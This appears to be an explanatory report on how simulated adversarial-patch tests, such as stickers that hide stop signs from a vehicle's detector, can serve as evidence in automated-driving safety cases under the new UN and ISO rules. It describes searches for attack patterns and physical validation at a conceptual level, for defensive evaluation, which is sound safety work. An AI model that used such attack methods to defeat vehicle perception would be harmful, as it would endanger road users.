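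A metric that finds no relationship might be insensitive, so the researchers built a positive control. They retrained two copies of the steering model on pictures with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle, and the copy learned to read the patch and ignore the road. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so that copy had to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, the researchers set the patch to match the original model's output, and both copies agreed with the original equally well. Their decisive maps differed, however. The map of the copy that read the patch was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy, and its DFF from the original model was 2.1 times the other copy's.

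The control worked only for the steering model, and the team could not build an equivalent for the other two. Results from a different way of calculating the decisive maps agreed well for the drivable-road model but only weakly for the others. Safaei and colleagues therefore treat DFF as a screening tool. Under their rule, a mismatch can block simulation evidence or send it for review, but a match cannot certify it, because a low DFF removes only one reason for doubt, for one model on one set of scenes.

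They did not test attacks, and their synthetic pictures came from image generators, not from a driving simulator such as CARLA. The check could still help in evaluating a defence. A team could photograph a few printed patches, render the same scenes, and compare the maps. If the defended detector ignores the patch in the simulator but depends on it in the photographs, the simulated null results should not count in the defence's favour.

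### What each result allows a developer to say

The table gives the strongest wording that each result supports, provided the developers also state the threat model, software version and simulator settings. None of the results supports an unqualified claim of "robust to physical attacks".

| Test result | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Published attacks fail against the defended model in one simulator | "These attacks, as this simulator renders them, did not fool this version of the model." |
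| An adaptive search also fails, with no positive control | "Our search found no attack in this simulator. We have not shown that it could have found one." |
| An adaptive search fails, after the same search found a planted weakness and the simulator reproduced known physical attacks | "A search able to find weaknesses of these known kinds found none in this simulator." |
| The same null result in a simulator that the developers did not use to build the defence | "The result does not depend on one renderer. Both simulators may omit the same effects." |
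| The simulated car stops in every closed-loop run | "The simulated vehicle tolerated the attacks we tried, at these speeds and with these settings." |
| Printed versions of the strongest simulated attacks fail on the real camera | "The strongest patterns we found did not fool the real system under the conditions we filmed." |
| The decisive maps match | "We found no sign that the model relies on different evidence in the simulator, for the scenes compared." |
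| A valid certificate for 60 per cent of test images | "For 60 per cent of these test images, no single patch of the stated size can change the classifier's label." |
| The smallest simulated margin exceeds the largest gap, both proven for all permitted attacks | "No attack in the stated set can make the real detector miss the sign in the situations covered." |
| One attack beats the defence in the simulator | "The defence does not stop every attack in this simulator, and the real system may be vulnerable to this one." |

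## What can simulated attack tests contribute to a safety case?

Before an automated vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer has to combine many test results into a *safety case*, an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case divides a claim, such as "the vehicle stops at stop signs", into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test report or a mathematical proof. It also explains why the evidence is good enough for each small claim, and why the small claims together establish the large one.

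*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The case limits this claim to a context in which SimLingo runs in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, and other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The claim therefore doesn't cover, for example, someone who designs a patch for a stop sign, because that person isn't behaving randomly.

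### Chance hazards and deliberate attacks

Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how severe it is, how likely it is and how well someone could control it, and Yu and colleagues do the same. For a hazard that arises by chance, simulation can help to estimate the likelihood. If situation $i$ occurs $e_i$ times per hour of driving, and the car fails in it with probability $q_i$, the expected number of failures per hour is

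$$\lambda = \sum_i e_i\, q_i.$$

Recordings of ordinary traffic give an estimate of $e_i$, and simulated runs give an estimate of $q_i$. Suppose that low sun stands directly behind a stop sign once in 1,000 hours of driving, and that the simulated car then misses the sign in 2 of 10,000 runs. Together, these rates imply one missed sign in five million hours. With only two failures, the true failure rate in the simulator could be about three times as high, and the simulator's own error adds to the uncertainty. More driving data and a better simulator will improve the estimate.

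For an attack, nobody can assign a value to $e_i$, because how often cars meet a particular patch depends on what people decide to do. The rate may be zero for years and then jump in the week after someone publishes a pattern that works. The value of $e_i$ also depends on $q_i$, because attackers prefer patterns that succeed.

Search results can't be used to estimate how often a system would fail in traffic either. In the *SimFusion* study, searches in CARLA averaged 129 failures in 320 tests. That ratio measures how well the search found failures, and it shouldn't be read as a 40 per cent chance of failure in traffic.

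Cybersecurity engineers rate how hard an attack is instead of how often it happens. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, the rating can take into account the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. A null result from a simulator is more useful for this rating than for estimating frequency. If a competent team with full access to the model searches for three months and finds nothing, this is some evidence that an attack of that type takes a lot of work. The evidence is only as good as the record of the effort, so the team should report its computing time, methods and access to the software. If the simulator does not model infrared light, the result does not cover an attacker with a cheap infrared lamp.

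### What the new rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. The two regulations have essentially the same content but fall under treaties that cover different groups of countries. UN Regulation No. 185 applies under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. The law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq that the UN Regulation is binding on the countries that apply it, while each party to the 1998 agreement decides whether and how to put the technical regulation into law.

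Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives a date roughly one month after the vote. The secretary of the UN working party responsible for the draft told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Herald, that he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

The official notice supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation is adopted and enters into force six months after the notice, on 30 January 2027. With the 62 parties that AFP counted, 13 would have to object to stop it, and the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

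Regulation No. 26 has its own text, document 139. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online index of vehicle rules, summarises it. Bennett Jones applies the one-month figure to this regulation, which may explain the confusion. Whatever the regulation's formal date, a manufacturer has no duty under it until a country adopts it.

Both regulations make the safety case central. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft as requiring claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, but setting no numerical performance thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The general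 benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", but Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that someone must still define how to measure equivalence to such a driver.

This benchmark is unusually hard to meet under adversarial attack, because a patch that hides a stop sign from a detector normally leaves the sign readable to a person, so a careful human driver would cope.

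Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible. Sidley reports that authorities would judge whether a simulation is suitable evidence and could require audits, demonstrations or more tests. An amendment that UN experts prepared for the June vote (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs) requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This may be the most useful provision for attack tests, because it gives an authority a reason to ask whether the simulator models infrared light or a rolling shutter. In the UK, where lawyers expect the government to follow the UN approach, Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, stresses that no single validation method is sufficient, so simulation must be combined with track tests and data from real roads.

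EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, authorities need criteria for assessing validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". Annex II contains the technical specifications, and authorities assess compliance with them under Annex III.

### Does a credible simulator make a null result credible?

A *credibility assessment* is the process of showing that a simulation is accurate enough for the decision it supports. The EU framework covers five points: what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions in question.

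The evidence for these properties often comes from the manufacturer. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches, including NASA's standard and the EU regulation, and finds that they rely largely on declarations, with few ways to verify independently what a developer or outside supplier reports. It also describes the EU rules as general and qualitative. The lack of independent verification matters most for null results, because they leave an assessor no attack pattern to print and check.

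A new standard should make the assessments more uniform. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the publication of ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment. Qualification covers how the environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. The standard can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

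Qualifying a simulator would give an authority better grounds to trust a simulated emergency stop. It would give much less support to a claim that no attack exists, because testers can still search poorly for attacks in a qualified simulator.

Lambertenghi and colleagues' review of 235 studies found that 76 per cent try to reduce the reality gap, mainly in traffic scenarios and perception. But reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will lead to the same verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues think researchers still have to establish which discrepancies affect test conclusions, and should judge each piece of evidence against the claim it is meant to support.

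The review divides a test into six components: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer and software that control it. A developer can then state whether each one was real or simulated. Labels such as "hardware in the loop", which means that some physical equipment takes part in a simulated test, don't show which components were real.

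The review also does not assume that a test with more physical components gives stronger evidence. In the Dirty Road experiments, for example, the Toyota Camry test used a real car but no real patch, so it could not show whether the patch would fool a camera, whereas the paper model road could. A safety case should use each test as evidence for the claim that its real components can support.

### Which rule covers a patch on a stop sign?

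If the wind blows a flyer onto a stop sign and the flyer happens to hide the sign from the detector, the incident falls under ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality". This standard covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, including those from misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. If someone designed the same flyer to fool the detector, the camera would record the same picture, but the flyer would be a security threat, which ISO 21448 leaves to ISO/SAE 21434.

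The cybersecurity rules don't clearly cover the flyer either. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. That entry could cover a patch, which manipulates what the camera collects. But because the attacker never touches the vehicle, a manufacturer could argue that a printed sign is outside the regulation's scope.

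UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for autonomous products and expects it to address security, but leaves the details of security engineering to other standards. The UN regulations on automated driving require manufacturers to maintain cybersecurity controls throughout the vehicle's life and report cybersecurity incidents, according to Bennett Jones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on cybersecurity planned to review these provisions and amendments to Regulation No. 155 at a meeting in April 2026.

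The performance requirements are a firmer basis. Sidley quotes a requirement from the draft that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, and another that the system's driving shall not cause a collision. The quoted text makes no exception for errors that someone causes on purpose. On that reading, a vehicle that drives past a stop sign because of a patch has failed the requirement, regardless of which department handles patches.

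The practical risk is that no department takes responsibility for physical attacks. A safety team may treat an adversarial patch as an attack and leave it out of its hazard analysis, while a security team that works mostly on networks, encryption keys and software updates may never test a camera against a sticker. A manufacturer can avoid this by giving physical attacks their own branch of the safety case, with a named owner and a link to the cybersecurity file. Guidance could also settle which team is responsible. GlobalAutoRegs' entry for the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a document that covers both simulation credibility and safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the successor to the UN drafting group has safety-case provisions on the agenda for its first meeting, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

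### "No roadside object can make the vehicle miss a stop sign"

A developer might report as evidence in a safety case that a search in a driving simulator ran 200 optimisations at 12 virtual junctions, with the car approaching at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and that the car stopped in every run.

The claim that no roadside object can make the vehicle miss a stop sign is false as it stands. No simulator is needed to show this, since a parked lorry or a bag can hide the sign. The benchmark of a careful human driver suggests limiting the claim to stop signs that such a driver would still see and read. The limited claim excludes the lorry but still covers the patch. It also covers an invisible infrared pattern, which a developer thinking only of printed stickers may not have intended.

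The evidence still doesn't reach the claim. To get there, the developer has to assume several things that the search did not test.

| Assumption | What the simulated search shows | What the developer should add |
|---|---|---|
| The search would have found a working pattern if the simulator could represent one | Nothing, without a control | A planted weakness that the search finds, and attacks designed around the whole vehicle, including its braking distance |
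| The simulator includes every effect that a roadside object could use | Nothing | A list of omitted effects, with a physical test, a design measure or an explicit exclusion for each |
| The real camera would record each pattern as the simulator drew it | Nothing | Films of printed patterns, taken with the car's own camera, including some that did badly in the simulator |
| The junctions tested represent the roads where the vehicle will drive | Results for 12 junctions and three speeds | Approaches chosen to cover the permitted roads, speeds, weather and light |
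| The tested software is the software on the road | True on the day of the test, if the versions match | A new search after each update that could affect perception or braking |

If a competent search, in a simulator checked against known physical attacks, finds no printed pattern that defeats this version of the driving system at the junctions tested, the developer can report that in the safety case. The result is useful, but it does not establish the broader claim that the system is safe from every object someone might put beside the road.

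A robustness certificate could close part of the gap for small patches, but PatchCleanser's traffic-sign results covered only a classifier. The developer would need a certificate for the complete detector.

A better approach may be to stop defending the camera alone and change the claim. Suppose that the vehicle carries a map of stop signs and brakes at every mapped sign, whether or not the camera finds it. The developer can then claim:

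"The vehicle stops at every junction where the map shows a stop sign, even if the camera never detects the sign, as long as the vehicle's estimated position is accurate to within two metres."

Simulation is much better suited to testing this claim. Nobody has to render a patch. The testers delete every stop-sign detection and see whether the car stops, as Wang and colleagues did for a share of the frames. If $O$ is the set of camera outputs that the vehicle can tolerate, then

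$$\text{the vehicle stops for every output in } O \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it stops under every attack that only produces outputs in } O.$$

Because the test starts from the effect of an attack instead of its cause, it applies whether the attacker uses ink, infrared or sound. Errors in how the simulator draws the sign therefore don't affect the argument. The simulator still has to model braking, road grip and position errors well enough, which the developer can check with ordinary drives on a test track.

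The argument has gaps, though they are easier to see. Road crews may put up a sign that isn't on the map, and an attacker can look for such a sign. If the vehicle uses the same camera to work out its position, a pattern might also disturb the position estimate, and deleting sign detections would not test for that. An attacker might also tamper with the GPS. Each of these gaps needs its own branch in the safety case. For signs missing from the map, the developer can rely only on the camera and can make only the weaker claim.

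### When the search finds an attack

Suppose the search succeeds, and a patch makes the simulated car drive through the junction at 35 mph. Safety engineers would call this result a *defeater*, meaning a reason to doubt a claim in the safety case. Besides recording it, the developer must test the attack physically, repair the system, or argue that the success was an artefact.

A physical test is often the quickest way to confirm that a perception system is vulnerable. The team prints the patch, puts it on a sign, and drives towards it with the car's camera running, then does the same with a clean sign. The test confirms the vulnerability if the detector finds the clean sign but misses the patched one on the part of the approach where the car would have to brake.

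If the patch fails on the road, the developer needs 59 independent drives without a successful attack to show, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that it succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time under those conditions. That result covers only one pattern, which the optimiser tuned to the simulator's images, whereas a real attacker would tune it to photographs. The developer should therefore rerun the search with footage from its own drives, print the improved pattern and test it again. If the patches from several such rounds also fail, the developer has much better evidence that the weakness does not carry over to the road than the first failure gave.

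A repair removes the known attack but may also invalidate older evidence, since a detector retrained on patches may behave differently in rain or at night. After the repair, the developer needs to search for new attacks as well as rerun the old tests, because of the pesticide paradox described earlier. A repair outside the detector, such as the map rule, is easier to justify because it does not depend on the model generalizing correctly from a set of examples.

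To argue that a simulated attack succeeded only because of an artefact, the developer has to identify the specific fault, correct it and show that the attack then fails. If the attack pattern shifted by two pixels between frames because it was pasted in carelessly, for example, the developer can fix the alignment and run the same attack again. The developer should also use the corrected simulator to rerun an attack that is known to work physically. If that attack now fails too, the correction may have weakened every attack, including real ones.

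If a developer says that the renderer's errors created a false success, an assessor should ask whether similar errors hid a real one. The developer can't trust the simulator for the 199 null results but dismiss it for the one success, unless the fault it has found could only have helped the attacker. Wrong colours, for instance, can either help or hinder an attack.

An assessor has another reason to look closely, because the developer benefits from finding that the attack is harmless. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. This concern applies particularly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after sale. In a fairly inexpensive check of the attack tests, an independent assessor could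 plant a weakness in a copy of the model without saying where, and see whether the developer's search finds it. The assessor could also choose which attack patterns to print.

### What simulation can carry, and what has to carry the rest

The argument that simulation is indispensable is strong for chance events. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) argues that vehicles are unlikely to meet high-risk situations in ordinary driving, and that the number of possible scenarios is effectively infinite. It also notes that an earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, already allows some simulated tests when a manufacturer seeks approval for variants of a system. Daniel Quirke of the driving software company Wayve, which contributed to the new ISO standard, told Highways News that simulation is at the core of any credible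 safety case.

The argument for simulating rare events applies to attacks too, since almost no test vehicle will come across an adversarial patch by accident. Without simulators, many developers would probably not search for attacks at all. But simulators can run only some of an infinite number of scenarios, so Koopman's warning about which events get simulated also applies to attacks.

Another view is that redundancy and in-service monitoring must make up for what simulation cannot show. The UN amendments from June have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, such as through fallback operation, redundancy or diverse systems. Redundancy helps only if one attack can't disable both parts. A second camera that runs the same model is a poor backup against a patch. LiDAR is a better backup for detecting a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt, although in the *AD²* experiments it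 did not always make up for a disturbed camera. For a stop sign, the map is probably the most independent source, because altering the sign does not change the map.

Monitoring after approval can test the assumptions in a safety case. According to the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023), the monitoring phase is meant to do this and to identify where a manufacturer must take remedial action. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Bennett Jones lists collisions, emergency manoeuvres and cybersecurity incidents among these events.

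A successful attack on a stop sign could easily fit none of these. If the car drives through an empty junction without detecting the sign, there is no collision or emergency braking, and the car's log may record an uneventful trip. Consumer Reports wants reports to include whether the system left its permitted conditions or needed remote help, and how many miles the fleet drove. These details would improve estimates of ordinary risk but would not reveal a patch.

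Recorded images could reveal an attack. The June amendments require images to be recorded from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At 30 mph, this takes in about 94 metres of the approach, including the distances at which Wang and colleagues' redesigned patterns worked. The map could also trigger the recording. Whenever a car passes a mapped stop sign that its camera did not detect, it could save the images and send them to the manufacturer.

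A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 50 stop signs a day would make 50,000 such comparisons daily. Most mismatches would come from hedges, dirt, faded paint or an outdated map, and an engineer would have to sort through them. The mismatch rate would directly measure how often the camera misses signs in ordinary traffic, and a developer could compare it with the simulator's estimate. If someone put a patch on a stop sign, many cars would suddenly start to miss it, and photographs of the sign would give the developer a real attack to reconstruct in the simulator, perhaps with Yuan and Zhang's method.

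This works only for attacks that someone has already used, and only at signs that are on the map and that several cars pass. An attacker who targets one particular car and removes the patch an hour later might leave a single mismatch among thousands.
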